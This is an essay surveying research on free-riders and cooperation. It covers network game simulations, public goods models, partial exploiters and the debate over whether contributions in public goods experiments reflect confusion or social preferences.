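If a defecting hub and a cooperating hub each have 50 neighbours, half of them cooperators, then in a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 the defecting hub earns 75 and the cooperating hub earns 25. Both earn much more than neighbours with two or three links, so those neighbours copy them. Being copied lowers the defecting hub's payoff, because its neighbours become defectors. Once only five of them cooperate, it earns 15. The cooperating hub's neighbours become cooperators, and once 45 of them cooperate, it earns 85. If the two hubs are neighbours, the defecting hub is now likely to copy the cooperating one.

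Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024), in *Other ways of computing payoffs and other decision rules*, reproduced the result and then checked how fragile it is. They simulated 10,000 players with about four links each on average, half of them cooperators at the start. The payoffs amount to a donation game with b/c of about 6.3. They changed one feature at a time, apart from a small adjustment to the update rule in the runs without total payoffs:

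| Change to the model | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | nearly 100% |
| Average payoff per neighbour instead of the total | very low |
| Each player plays with one random neighbour per round | none |
| Players choose at random 1% of the time | about 50% |
| Every interaction costs each player 0.25 | much lower |
| b/c of about 3.7 | none |
| 20% cooperators at the start | very low |
| 10% cooperators at the start | usually none |
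| Everyone has a similar number of links | defection prevails |

The most damaging objection is that averaging payoffs over links removes the hubs' advantage. A cooperating hub with 50 cooperating neighbours earns 100 from them, or 2 from each. A defector whose only link is to that hub earns 3. The hub has no reason to copy the defector when players compare totals, but the defector looks more successful when they compare averages. Santos and Pacheco acknowledged in 2006 that dividing payoffs by the number of interactions affects their results.

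A cost per link does similar damage. Players with the most links lose the most, and the cost applies even to links with defectors. A cooperating hub therefore needs more cooperating neighbours to earn enough for others to copy it.

Total payoffs are a reasonable assumption where each extra partner brings extra income for little extra effort. This may describe a trading firm better than a person, whose time is limited. For people, payoffs probably fall somewhere between totals and averages, and I wouldn't expect cooperation to be nearly complete, as it is in the original model.

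The last row of the table also shows how much the b/c rule depends on its assumptions. On networks where everyone had a similar number of links, defection prevailed even though b/c was 6.3 and players had only four neighbours on average. The rule doesn't cover this case because players used a form of proportional imitation instead of death-birth updating, and their payoffs strongly affected what they copied.

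*Cooperative scale-free networks despite the presence of defector hubs* (2009) examines networks that grew while their members were already playing. These networks supported high levels of cooperation even though defectors held some of the hubs. The usual account of how cooperation survives on scale-free networks, in which cooperators hold the hubs, may therefore apply mainly when the network exists before the game starts.

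### Coexistence or all-or-nothing

Starting with fewer cooperators ruined cooperation in the scale-free simulations, whereas the starting share hardly mattered in Nowak and May's middle band. Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012) offer an explanation in *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks*. They simulated players using the Fermi rule in a prisoner's dilemma. For every possible share of cooperators, they estimated whether the share was more likely to rise or fall next, averaging over 20 million simulations for each type of network.

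On a network of 1,000 players with four neighbours each, the share of cooperators tended to rise when it was fairly low and fall when it was high, so the population spent most of its time at an intermediate mixture. Although each pair of neighbours played a prisoner's dilemma, the population as a whole behaved like a well-mixed population playing the snowdrift game, a milder dilemma.

Scale-free networks with the same average number of links had a tipping point instead, below which cooperators tended to die out and above which they tended to take over completely. Cooperators first have to occupy the hubs, which is hard for a few isolated players, but once they do, their strategy spreads quickly.

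The tipping point also moves. Cooperators who start at random positions have no clusters, so their share falls at first. The survivors form clusters, which lowers the share they need to recover. Pinheiro and colleagues show two runs with the same payoffs, both starting from 50% cooperators. In one, enough cooperators survived until the tipping point dropped below their share, and everyone ended up cooperating. In the other, too few survived, and everyone ended up defecting.

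Cooperation therefore survives beside free-riders only on the first kind of network. On the second, one side eventually eliminates the other, and which side wins may depend on chance. Some of the coexistence also depends on a very mild dilemma. Pinheiro and colleagues' example of how coexistence develops over time corresponds to a donation game with b/c = 101, while the two scale-free runs correspond to b/c = 5.

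### Newer theory

*Edge Games* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) treats the links of a network as the players. All the links that meet at a node form a group and play a public goods game, so each link belongs to two groups. Cooperation spreads to the whole network if the multiplication factor r is larger than the highest number of links at any node. But the number of links at a node is also the size of its group, so this condition makes the marginal return on a contribution greater than 1 in every group. Each player then gains by contributing, whatever the others do, and there is no free-rider problem to overcome. The model may be useful for choosing partners, its intended purpose, but it is weak evidence that structure protects cooperation.

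Multilayer models are more relevant. People belong to several networks at once, for example at work and online, and success in one may affect whom others copy in another. *Coupling with opinion dynamics promotes prosocial behavior in multilayer networks* (Bhaumik and Masuda, 2026) combines two networks with the same members. Members play the donation game on the first network and hold one of two opinions on the second, where the stronger opinion brings a higher payoff whatever anyone else thinks. Members whose two payoffs add up to a high total tend to spread their strategy on the first network and their opinion on the second.

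The second network can help cooperation even though it contains no dilemma. Two players competing for the same empty site are two steps apart. If a cooperator is more likely than players two steps away to hold the stronger opinion, it gets extra payoff in that competition, and its neighbours become more likely to copy its cooperation too. If it is less likely to hold that opinion, the second network makes cooperation harder.

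The effect is often small. On a ring of ten players, cooperation needs b/c above 8/3, or about 2.67. The simple rule gives 2, but it is inaccurate for so few players. Adding a second ring where a new opinion is twice as strong as the old one lowers the threshold to 2.57. An earlier model by Su and colleagues, which has a donation game on both rings, lowers it to 1.74 when b/c on the second ring is 10. The new opinion would need to be almost 11 times as strong as the old one to match that.

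The direction of the effect also varies. Bhaumik and Masuda checked all 2.76 million distinct combinations of two six-player networks and a starting position. In 81% of them, selection in the first network favours spite, which means paying a cost to harm others, and only 17% have a positive b/c above which selection favours cooperation. Within that 17%, a stronger new opinion makes cooperation easier in about 37% of cases and harder in the rest, while a weaker one does the reverse. Six-player networks are an extreme case, and cooperation did much better on random networks of 15. Still, promoting cooperation by spreading an opinion would require knowing the direction of the effect first.

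I find the results for two real networks more sobering. In a law firm with 71 members, cooperation on the firm's own network requires a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) above 52.4. In a school class of 29 pupils, no positive ratio is high enough. These figures assume death-birth updating and weak selection, the conditions under which the b/c rule was derived. They suggest that dense real networks may give cooperators little protection.

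### What free-riders in these models know

The defectors in these models resemble egocentric free-riders in that higher payoffs attract them. But they copy neighbours that earn more without understanding whether the same action would raise their payoff in their own position.

In Nowak and May's model with T = 1.6, a defector on a straight border with cooperators earns 4.8 and switches to cooperation because a cooperator next to it earns 5. That cooperator has five cooperating neighbours, while the defector has only three and would earn 3 if it alone switched. All the border defectors switch together, so each earns 5 in the next round. But a defector that held out while the others switched would have five cooperating neighbours and earn 8. An egocentric free-rider who knew the payoffs would hold out, as agents who calculate their best response do.

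So the cluster of cooperators grows because defectors mistake the benefit of a good position for the benefit of cooperating. They are ignorant as well as self-interested, and here their ignorance helps cooperation. Taken literally, death-birth updating involves no such mistake, because a free-rider dies instead of switching. That describes microbes well, but neither "egocentric" nor "ignorant" fits a microbe, because it has no reasons for free-riding.

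## The view that some free-riders help to sustain cooperation

In Nowak and May's middle band, about 70% of players went on defecting for as long as the simulation ran. The cooperators got nothing from them and would have done better without them. So it takes more than survival side by side to show that free-riders help. Three claims are easy to confuse here:

- **Coexistence:** free-riders and cooperators both last.
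- **Stability:** free-riders belong to an arrangement that restores itself after a small disturbance.
- **Dependence:** without the free-riders, there would be less cooperation.

Only the claim that cooperation depends on free-riders would mean that they sustain it. The models in this section differ considerably in how many of the claims they support.

### Contributors surrounded by free-riders

Bramoullé and Kranton (2007), in *Public goods in networks*, study goods that benefit both the person who provides them and that person's neighbours, as when one household clears a shared path. A player's payoff is

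B(own contribution + neighbours' contributions) − c × own contribution

Here c is the cost of a unit, and each further unit raises the benefit B by less than the one before. The units are scaled so that a player with no help from anyone would give exactly 1. A best responder therefore tops up what its neighbours give to a total of 1, and gives nothing if they already give 1 or more.

Bramoullé and Kranton show that every network has an equilibrium in which some players give 1 and all the others give nothing. The contributors form a maximal independent set, which means that no two of them are linked and everyone else is linked to at least one of them. Both conditions follow from the best response. If two contributors were neighbours, each would have a reason to stop, and a player with no contributing neighbour would have a reason to start. The best-shot game, in which players give all or nothing,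 has exactly the same equilibria, as *Statistical Mechanics of maximal independent sets* (2009) notes.

Most networks have several such sets. In a star with four leaves, either the hub contributes alone or the four leaves contribute and the hub free-rides. Bramoullé and Kranton (2015) add in *Games Played on Networks* that the number of equilibria can grow exponentially with the number of players.

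This sharp division of roles depends on two assumptions. One is that a neighbour's contribution is worth as much as one's own. Their 2015 chapter gives the example of six players in two groups of three, each linked to all three members of the other group. If a neighbour's unit is worth less than a third of one's own, then in the only equilibrium everyone gives the same positive amount. Above a third, equal giving becomes unstable, and one group can free-ride entirely on the other.

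The other assumption is that benefits flow both ways along a link. *Public Goods Provision in Directed Networks* (2025) extends the model to one-way links, where the contributors must form a set called a kernel, meaning that none of them benefits from another and every free-rider benefits from at least one of them. Some networks have no kernel. Suppose A benefits from B, B from C, and C from A. If A gives 1, C free-rides, so B has to give 1, but then A would rather stop. In the only equilibrium, each gives a half.

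### Which arrangements last

An equilibrium is stable if best responses lead back to it after a small change in what players give. For an equilibrium with no others arbitrarily close to it, the 2007 condition for stability is that some players give 1, the rest give nothing, and every free-rider has at least two contributing neighbours.

The star shows why two are necessary. Suppose the hub of a star with four leaves is the only contributor, and its contribution slips from 1 to 0.99. Each leaf makes up the missing 0.01. The hub now receives 0.04 from the leaves, so it cuts its own contribution to 0.96, and each leaf raises its contribution to 0.04. If the hub and leaves keep taking turns, the shortfall quadruples each time until their roles reverse. The hub's contribution falls to 0.84, 0.36 and then 0, while each leaf's rises to 0.16, 0.64 and then 1.

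When the leaves contribute, the same sort of small drop in contributions does not last. If every leaf drops to 0.9, the hub still receives 3.6 and has no reason to contribute. The leaves get nothing from the hub, so they go back to 1.

| | Hub contributes | Leaves contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Total contributions | 1 | 4 |
| Units that benefit the hub | 1 | 4 |
| Units that benefit each leaf | 1 | 1 |
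| Stable | no | yes |

The stable outcome has four times the contributions, but it is worse for the group. Only the hub benefits from the three extra units, and each is worth less to the hub than it cost the leaf that gave it, because the benefit of a further unit falls below c once a player has 1. Bramoullé and Kranton point out that specialisation benefits society when the contributors together have links to many others, which is true of the hub but not of the leaves. So "helping cooperation", if that means raising contributions, can make the group worse off in this model.

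The two-neighbour condition leaves out many networks. In a pair, any two contributions that add up to 1 are an equilibrium, such as 1 and 0 or 0.7 and 0.3. No single split is stable, because after a small change the players settle on a nearby split instead of returning to the original. *Stability in Games with Continua of Equilibria* (Bervoets and Faure, 2018) reports that at least 99.5% of the 11.7 million networks of ten players have connected ranges of equilibria like this. It therefore considers the stability of whole ranges, and shows that every network has at least one stable equilibrium or stable range. The arrangement with the largest possible number of full contributors is always a stable equilibrium or part of a stable range.

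Total contributions are the same throughout a connected range. In a pair, the total is always 1, however often the two players swap roles. Which player free-rides may therefore change over time without changing the level of cooperation. Someone who followed only one player could mistake such a change for a collapse in cooperation.

### What neighbours do when someone stops giving

Suppose the hub of the star contributes alone and then becomes a fixed free-rider. The leaves lose their only source of the good, so each raises its contribution from 0 to 1, and total contributions rise from 1 to 4. Conditional cooperators would do the opposite because they match their neighbours' contributions rather than make up for missing ones. In the averaging model, a fixed free-rider at the centre of a star brought everyone else's contributions to zero in a single round.

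Compensation is weaker where the two-neighbour condition holds. If the leaves are contributing and one of them becomes a fixed free-rider, the hub still receives 3 and still contributes nothing, so the total falls from 4 to 3 and stays there. Whenever every free-rider has at least two contributing neighbours, losing one still leaves at least one, so nobody has a reason to replace the lost contribution. Bramoullé and Kranton's later chapter describes such free-riders as a kind of dam, because a small change on one side of them has no effect on the other. This limits the damage a new free-rider does.

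The replacement may come later. If two opposite players on a ring of four each contribute 1, the other two each have two contributing neighbors. When one contributor stops for good, the two free-riders do nothing, because the remaining contributor still gives them 1. But they now depend on that player alone. If that player gives even slightly less, both free-riders start contributing, and the reduction grows as it did in the star until they each give 1 and the last contributor stops. Total contributions fall from 2 to 1, then return to 2.

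Removing a free-rider from the network changes nobody's contribution, because the others were getting nothing from it. If the free-riding hub leaves the star, all four leaves still give 1. But if someone forces the hub to give 1, all four leaves stop, and total contributions fall from 4 to 1. So free-riding keeps contributions up here only in the sense that the free-rider's contribution would have crowded out more than it added. The group would still be better off with the hub contributing, for the reason given above.

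The model thus gives good support to the claims that free-riders and cooperators can coexist and that their coexistence is stable, but it supports the claim that cooperation depends on free-riders only in that odd sense. Its free-riders are egocentric, and they know the payoffs and see what their neighbours give. Agents with wrong beliefs about either might reach a different outcome.

### Partial exploiters

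One can test more directly whether cooperation depends on a certain kind of free-rider by running the same population with and without them. Otsubo, Kido and Mori (2026) did this in *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation* for the "triangle contributors" who made up 12% of the participants in Zurich. Otsubo and colleagues call the strategy "Hump" and put its share at about 10% across earlier samples.

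In the simulations, a Hump player matches the others' average contribution if it is below 50%, and gives 100% minus that average if it is above. Hump players compete with full contributors, full defectors, and conditional cooperators, who always match the average. There are 250 groups of 3 to 16 players. Within each group, players adjust to one another until their contributions settle, and strategies that earn more then leave more offspring. Every population starts with only defectors and runs for 50,000 generations, and each newborn player has a 1% chance of getting a random strategy.

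The population has no network. New random groups form in each generation, so cooperators get no protection from being near one another.

The good itself can be roughly linear or close to all-or-nothing, with a threshold at an average contribution of 50%. A parameter K sets how steep the rise is. At K = 16, the results depend heavily on group size:

| Group size | Most common strategies | Overall cooperation |
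|---|---|---|
| 4 | conditional cooperators 96% | high |
| 12 | Hump 56%, full contributors 23% | 56% |
| 16 | defectors 49%, Hump 26%, conditional cooperators 22% | 5% |

Defectors took over in groups of nine or more without Hump, but when Hump was added, it and full contributors kept defectors from taking over in groups of 8 to 13. In small groups, where conditional cooperators already sustained cooperation well without Hump, adding it slightly reduced cooperation.

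In one of the paper's main cases, a full set of contributions from a group of twelve is worth 4.8 to each player, and the group produces the good only if the average contribution is above 50%. An all-Hump group falls short, settling at 44%, and each player has only the 0.56 it kept from its endowment of 1. If a full contributor replaces one of the twelve, the other eleven raise their contributions slightly, to about 47.6%. This brings the average to 52%, so the group produces the good. The full contributor gets 4.8 and each Hump player about 5.3.

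So the full contributor earns less than its groupmates but far more than it would in a group of only Hump players. Full contributors spread when they are rare, but when they are common, Hump players earn more by relying on their contributions. Neither strategy can eliminate the other, and at this group size neither defectors nor conditional cooperators can invade the mixture.

Full defectors do not easily form such a partnership. A single full contributor among eleven of them raises the average to only 8%, which is too little to have any effect, so contributors cannot begin to spread. At this marginal return of 0.4, a mixture of full contributors and full defectors is possible only in groups of at least 11, and even then Hump players can invade it.

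The result depends on Hump players cutting back at the right point. If they start to give less before the group reaches its threshold, the strategy does badly and can undermine cooperation. Otsubo and colleagues leave open whether real people adjust their turning point to the particular public good.

All three claims, including dependence, hold in this model under the right conditions. But Hump players are mild free-riders. In the example they give nearly half of what they have, more than many cooperative people give in experiments. Without them in the simulation, full defectors take their place. The comparison therefore shows that partial free-riders can keep out worse ones, not that a group benefits from people who give nothing.

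### Free-riders who sign but do not arrange

People who cooperate fully can also free-ride by leaving others to pay for arranging the cooperation. *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2017) studies this in the donation game. Before playing, a "proposer" offers an agreement to cooperate and pays a set-up cost. An "acceptor" signs and keeps to the agreement but never proposes one, so it free-rides by avoiding the set-up cost. Anyone who breaks an agreement has to compensate the partner. Players meet at random, so this model has no network either.

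Acceptors turn out to matter when the game takes place once and proposers have to pay before they know whether the other player will sign. With b = 3, c = 1 and a set-up cost of 0.25, the payoffs to the player on the left are:

| | Meets a proposer | Meets an acceptor | Meets a defector who won't sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 1.75 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Acceptor | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Defector who won't sign | 0 | 0 | 0 |

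Two acceptors get nothing from each other because neither proposes, and without an agreement they both defect.

A few proposers among defectors lose 0.25 in nearly every meeting and die out. Acceptors among defectors do exactly as well as the defectors, so their numbers can grow by chance. Once acceptors make up more than an eighth of the population, proposers meet enough willing partners to earn more than the defectors, so proposers spread. The population then settles at 87.5% proposers and 12.5% acceptors, where both earn 1.75. Acceptors thus allow cooperation to recover from general defection. In the simulations without acceptors, defectors who would not sign took over.

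If proposers pay only after the other player has agreed, they lose nothing when refused, so they can spread without the help of acceptors. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues found that removing acceptors in this case left only proposers in the population and slightly increased cooperation.

In repeated games, acceptors mostly harmed cooperation. The set-up cost is spread over many rounds, so proposers could usually keep defectors out on their own, and acceptors only made it harder for proposers to become established. The exception was when players often made mistakes and proposers paid in advance. When players could apologise for a defection and carry on, and the cost of apologising was low, a worse kind of acceptor took over that signed, defected and apologised every time.

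Dependence holds for one-shot games with payment in advance, but not in most of the other cases. Even in those one-shot games, the acceptors free-ride only on the 0.25. They pay the full cost of cooperating with anyone who offers them an agreement, and cooperation fails only when two acceptors meet, which happens in about 1.6% of encounters.

### Groups with too many cooperators

In *The costs of too much cooperation*, the philosopher Pedroso (2023) argues that free-riders can be good for a group. The claim is about how well the group does, not how much its members cooperate.

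Pedroso's main example is a yeast experiment by MacLean and colleagues. One strain released an enzyme, invertase, that breaks down sugar for every cell nearby, while the other used the sugar without making the enzyme. Populations containing both strains were the largest when the sugar ran out. Yeast cells that take up sugar faster produce fewer new cells from each unit of it. A population of mostly enzyme producers therefore grew fast but wasted sugar, and free-riders slowed its growth.

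Pedroso also gives a simple model in which a group with a share x of cooperators has a total benefit of √x + (1 − x). The first term is what cooperators produce, with diminishing returns, and the second is what free-riders add by doing something else, such as reproducing. The total is highest, at 1.25, when a quarter of the group cooperates. It is 1 when everyone cooperates, but also 1 when no one does, which is hard to reconcile with Pedroso's warning that groups fall apart without enough cooperators. The model does little more than illustrate how an intermediate share of cooperators can be optimal.

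The other half of the argument is that free-riders can help a group survive. Insect colonies often contain inactive workers who live off the work of others but step in when active workers tire or die. Bumble bees cool their nest by fanning their wings, and some start only at higher temperatures than others, so the colony's effort rises with the heat. These free-riders are useful as a reserve only because they can stop free-riding.

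In the yeast case, too, free-riders are useful because the cooperators lack information. These cells make invertase whatever the sugar level. MacLean and colleagues' model implies that if the cooperators could adjust production to the amount of sugar, free-riders would no longer make the group more efficient.

None of this shows that cooperation depends on free-riders in the sense defined above. Removing free-riders from the yeast would raise the share of cooperators to 100% but lower the yield. If groups with a higher yield or a reserve of workers survive longer, cooperation might last longer too, but showing this would require a further argument about competition between groups. Pedroso also describes the opposite result, in which bacteria that build a floating mat together abruptly lost it when non-contributors joined.

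### Are these prisoner's dilemmas?

Several of the results above come from games that are not strict prisoner's dilemmas, because free-riding does not always give the higher payoff. In Bramoullé and Kranton's model, a player with no contributing neighbours gains by contributing. If every unit contributed were instead worth the same amount, and less than its cost, best responders would always contribute nothing. There would then be no contributors to free-ride on, and nobody would compensate for others' free-riding.

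Agreements change the game in another way, because a player who signs and then defects owes compensation. In Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues' main example, the compensation is 4. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player who signs and then defects against a cooperator gets 3 − 4 = −1, whereas cooperating would give 3 − 1 = 2. Once two players have signed, neither has a reason to defect. The yeast result is also impossible in the donation game, because each donation adds b − c to the group's total, so a group always does best if everyone donates.

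The objection has less force against the partial exploiters. With a steep threshold, contributors can get back at least as much as they give. But Hump players also did well at K = 8, where the return on a small extra contribution never exceeds about 0.83, so contributing is always a loss if the others don't react. In the group of twelve, a Hump player who becomes a full contributor would see their payoff fall from 2.37 to 2.27 if the other eleven stayed at 44%. Because the others respond by giving a little more, it rises to 2.60. The reaction of the partial free-riders makes contributing worthwhile here, much as the prospect of later rounds can in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

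The other results are still relevant outside theory despite this objection. For many goods the first few contributions matter most, and Otsubo and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that thresholds are common in real social dilemmas. They also cite a long-term study of lending groups that had to reach a repayment threshold. Outright free-riding was rare, but in most groups some members paid less than their share and others made up just enough to reach the threshold. This is consistent with cooperators and free-riders coexisting, but it can't show that cooperation depends on free-riders, because the same pattern would appear if the members who paid less were simply taking advantage of the rest.

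## The view that much free-riding comes from not knowing the payoffs

The free-riders in Bramoullé and Kranton's model know exactly what they gain by leaving the work to a neighbour, but people in experiments often don't. Supporters of the "Confused Learners" hypothesis think this ignorance causes most early contributions, which they see as mistakes, and that much of the later free-riding comes from players who have learned that it earns them more.

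Ignorance would then explain giving at least as much as withholding. A player can also withhold by mistake, for example because they don't see that contributions enrich the group, but most of the experiments are about mistaken giving.

### Contributing to a black box

In 2013 Burton-Chellew and West published an experiment in which some participants played a public goods game without knowing it. They could put coins into a virtual "black box", which returned some coins each round. They did not know that other people were paying into the same pool, so they could not give out of kindness or cut back because others gave too little.

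Even so, their contributions looked much like those of players who knew the rules and saw what their groupmates gave. In both conditions, the average contribution started at 40–50% and fell to about 15% by the 16th and final round, when most players gave nothing.

The black-box players who ended up giving nothing resembled both kinds of free-rider. Like egocentric free-riders, they had learned that holding back raised their own payoffs, but like ignorant ones, they did not know that it lowered anyone else's.

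### How learning can look like growing selfishness

Suppose a player in the five-person game with a marginal return of 0.6 looks only at their own payoff, like Tomassini and Antonioni's simulated agents. The player changes their contribution a little each round, continuing in the same direction if the payoff rises and turning back if it falls. Their contribution therefore tends to drift towards zero. The player wanted money from the start, but someone who saw only the contributions would think a generous person was becoming selfish.

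The same rule can produce behaviour that looks like conditional cooperation. If the player and two groupmates each give one more unit in the same round, the player's payoff rises by 3 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.8. The player attributes the gain to their own giving and gives more next time, as if returning the groupmates' generosity.

In 2015 Burton-Chellew, Nax and West compared several rules of behaviour in games that gave players different amounts of information. A learning rule aimed at personal income explained individual behaviour best. Burton-Chellew concluded that people in these games are probably just learning how to improve their own income, whatever altruistic impulses they may have.

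Learning of this kind is slow when other people's contributions hide the cost of one's own. Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, measure how much of the possible range of payoffs a player controls. With marginal return m (below 1) and group size N, they define

influence = (1 − m) / [(1 − m) + m(N − 1)]

The top line is the most a player can lose by contributing. The bottom line adds the most the others can give them.

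The experiment tested the idea on 216 people, who each had 20 coins a round for 16 rounds. They knew only that the box's output depended partly on their input and partly on "chance". Afterwards, 57% wrote that the experiment was about risk, gambling or investing, and at most five people mentioned anything social.

The fourth column below adds a calculation of the chance that a player who contributes everything in one round and nothing in the next will earn less in the second round, if each groupmate gives everything or nothing at random.

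| Group size | Marginal return | Influence | Chance that stopping seems to lose money | Contributions in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 43% | 6% | fell from 46% to 15% |
| 12 | 0.4 | 12% | 26% | ended just over 50% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 11% | 31% | ended just over 50% |

In the last two settings, contributions held up for 16 rounds among people who had no reason to cooperate. Cooperation in an experiment may therefore persist only because the players have not yet worked out what contributing costs them.

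Burton-Chellew and West then looked for the same pattern in 237 published treatments with 17,940 participants. On average, contributions started at 49% and fell by 2.4 percentage points a round. They fell faster where players had more influence over their own payoffs. This influence mattered less when players could also see what their groupmates earned, as one would expect if they could then learn by comparison.

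Larger groups and higher returns also let each contribution do more good, so altruists might keep contributing for longer in those games. Burton-Chellew and West tested several versions of this explanation, and none fitted as well as influence. But they were comparing averages from different experiments. The black box is better evidence that learning alone can cause a decline, though its players have to start out confused, so it can't show how many ordinary players are confused.

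The clearest sign that people withhold by mistake comes from ten further games, with 255 participants, in which the marginal return was above 1. Giving everything was best for both the player and the group, yet people began by giving only about 66%. Some may have held back out of spite, to stop others from gaining, but spite would not easily explain why contributions rose faster where players had more influence, as expected if players were learning.

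### Playing against computers

In 2016 Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West had people fill in a contribution table like the one Fischbacher and Gächter used, but with computers as groupmates, so that contributing only lost them money. According to *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*, about half were still classified as conditional cooperators, a similar share to that with human groupmates. These conditional cooperators were also more likely than free-riders to misunderstand the game, although everyone had answered control questions about the payoffs.

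In a later experiment, 845 participants filled in the table twice, once for people and once for computers. Only 7% cooperated conditionally with people but did not cooperate with computers. Participants contributed 89% as much to computers as to people.

Burton-Chellew and Guérin found a similar pattern in their 616 participants. Before the main game, 82% gave something to computers, and the average gift was 41% of the endowment. In the first round with people, the average was 47%. If giving to computers comes entirely from confusion, and people are equally confused when they play with humans, concern for others accounts for only about 6 of those 47 percentage points.

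At the end, only 25% correctly answered that the contribution that earns a player the most in a single round doesn't depend on what others contribute. When asked about their motives, 54% said they had wanted to make as much money as possible, 28% to avoid unequal outcomes, 12% to help the group, and 6% to earn more than the others.

Participants' understanding of the payoffs did not always match their behavior. Of the 153 who answered the payoff question correctly, and so apparently understood that giving doesn't pay, 105 had given money to the computers before the main game. Of the 112 who had given the computers nothing, 64 did not answer the question correctly, so people can also free-ride without understanding why it pays.

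The main part of the experiment varied what players saw after each of nine rounds:

| Information after each round | Average fall per round, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 |
| Groupmates' contributions | 1.9 |
| Own earnings | 3.6 |
| Both | 3.4 |

Showing players their earnings as well as the group's contributions made contributions fall by an extra 1.5 points a round. Anyone who understands the game can work out their earnings from the contributions, so seeing them should not change what they do. Burton-Chellew and Guérin therefore take the extra fall as evidence of learning, but seeing their earnings may simply have made players think more about money.

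They go too far in calling the effect of seeing groupmates' contributions negligible. Contributions fell almost twice as fast with this information as with none. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but only 21 groups played without information, and the estimate is compatible with contributions falling anywhere from 2.2 points faster to about half a point slower when players had it. The experiment gives good evidence that earnings matter, but it doesn't settle how much conditional cooperation adds.

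### The case for social preferences

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), on the other side of the debate, accept that people give to computers but argue in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games* that social norms may be the main reason. People who normally share in a group may do the same when the group consists of machines. The 41% that Burton-Chellew and Guérin observed would then reflect a social habit, and subtracting it from contributions to humans would remove much of the social behaviour they want to measure.

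Wang and colleagues also made participants answer ten control questions correctly before playing. Afterwards, they reported that only 2.5% misunderstood the game in their first experiment and 4% in their second.

Two groups of critics replied in the same year. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that 74% of participants in the second experiment failed the question that Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West had used. The same people therefore look 4% confused or 74% confused depending on the question:

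- Wang and colleagues asked how much to contribute to maximise one's own benefit when the others have given 30 units in total.
- The older question asked whether the best contribution for one's own earnings in a round depends on what others contribute.

The answers are zero and no, and someone who fully understands the game should get both right. A player could pass the first question and fail the second by believing, for instance, that contributing pays once the others give more than 30. Strømland and colleagues suggest that players may also mistakenly think their own choice can influence what others do in the same round. But the second question is also more abstract, and some people may fail it without being confused about the choice they face.

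Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) object in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* that Wang and colleagues could not show that better instruction had removed the confusion, because they had no comparison group with fewer control questions. An earlier experiment by Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström tested whether players understood what was best for themselves and what was best for the group, and found substantial confusion about both. A player who misunderstands what is best for the group can become an ignorant free-rider.

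Wang, Li and colleagues argue in *Reply to Strømland et al* that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation, and they make the same argument in their reply to Fosgaard and Wengström. This is sensible advice for designing new experiments, but it doesn't settle how to interpret the old ones.

Confusion is also hard to minimise. In the online experiment *Is intuition really cooperative?*, 43% of participants given short instructions knew both what was best for themselves and what was best for the group. With long instructions and worked examples, the share fell to 32%. Adding a tool raised it to 51%.

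A more direct test is to tell people which strategies maximise individual and group income. *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* did this with some participants and found no significant effect on their contribution tables, their beliefs about others or their contributions in a repeated game. If most giving came from not knowing the selfish strategy, the information should have reduced it. Some participants may not have absorbed what they read, as the failure of the long instructions suggests, but the result is still a serious problem for the confusion account.

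The pattern of decline is also hard to explain by learning. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) compared a standard game with one that gave players limited information, and found that simple learning could not generate the dynamics that researchers usually attribute to conditional cooperators. Contributions also jump when experimenters unexpectedly restart a game, though players who had learned that giving loses money should not need to learn it again. A seminar abstract from the University of Trento, *Investigating the Restart Effect in Social Dilemmas*, attributes the jump to self-interest combined with mistaken beliefs about the payoffs. Self-interested players might, for example, hope that giving early will encourage others to give.

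Some results don't clearly support either side. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, raising the marginal return from 0.4 to 0.8 left contributions in a one-shot game practically unchanged. At the higher return, each unit contributed gave the others twice as much and cost the giver a third as much, so altruists who understood the game should have given more. Confused players might ignore the change, but so might people who follow a norm of giving about half.

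On balance, contributions are a poor measure of kindness, and learning probably explains a good part of their decline in many games. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that conditional cooperation is only a misunderstanding.

### Beliefs that experience never corrects

In the cases discussed so far, players' ignorance is temporary because they learn from feedback. But an agent that contributes nothing may get no useful feedback. *Learning and Selfconfirming Equilibria in Network Games* (Battigalli, Panebianco and Pin, 2018) analyses this problem using self-confirming equilibrium, in which every agent does what is best given its beliefs and observes exactly what those beliefs predict. Unlike in a Nash equilibrium, the beliefs may be wrong about things the agent doesn't observe.

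In their model an agent that contributes an amount a earns

αa − ½a² + ax

α is the value of a first small contribution when the neighbours have no effect, and x is what the neighbours' actions add to or take from the value of each unit. The agent knows α but not x. Its best choice is to contribute α + x if that is positive, and nothing otherwise.

Suppose an agent has α = 0.1 and its neighbours make its contributions more valuable, so that x is 0.3, but the agent believes that x is −0.2. It calculates 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, concludes that any contribution would lower its payoff, and gives nothing. Its payoff is 0, as it expected, though giving 0.4 would have raised it to 0.08. Giving nothing yields 0 whatever x is, so the agent learns nothing about x and makes the same choice in the next round.

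A single small experiment would free it. If it gave 0.1, it would expect to lose 0.015 but would in fact gain 0.035, and from that figure it could calculate x exactly. The trap therefore holds only under particular conditions:

- Contributing must really be worthwhile for the agent, which means that α + x is positive.
- The agent must be able to believe otherwise. If every belief open to it recommended at least a small contribution, the self-confirming equilibria would be the same as the Nash equilibria.
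- It must observe only its own payoff, and not what contributing brings to others in a similar position.
- It must choose what seems best now and never experiment.

The first condition rules out a selfish player in a single round of the linear public goods game, where contributing does lose the player money. The trap matters for goods where contributing some amount makes the contributor money.

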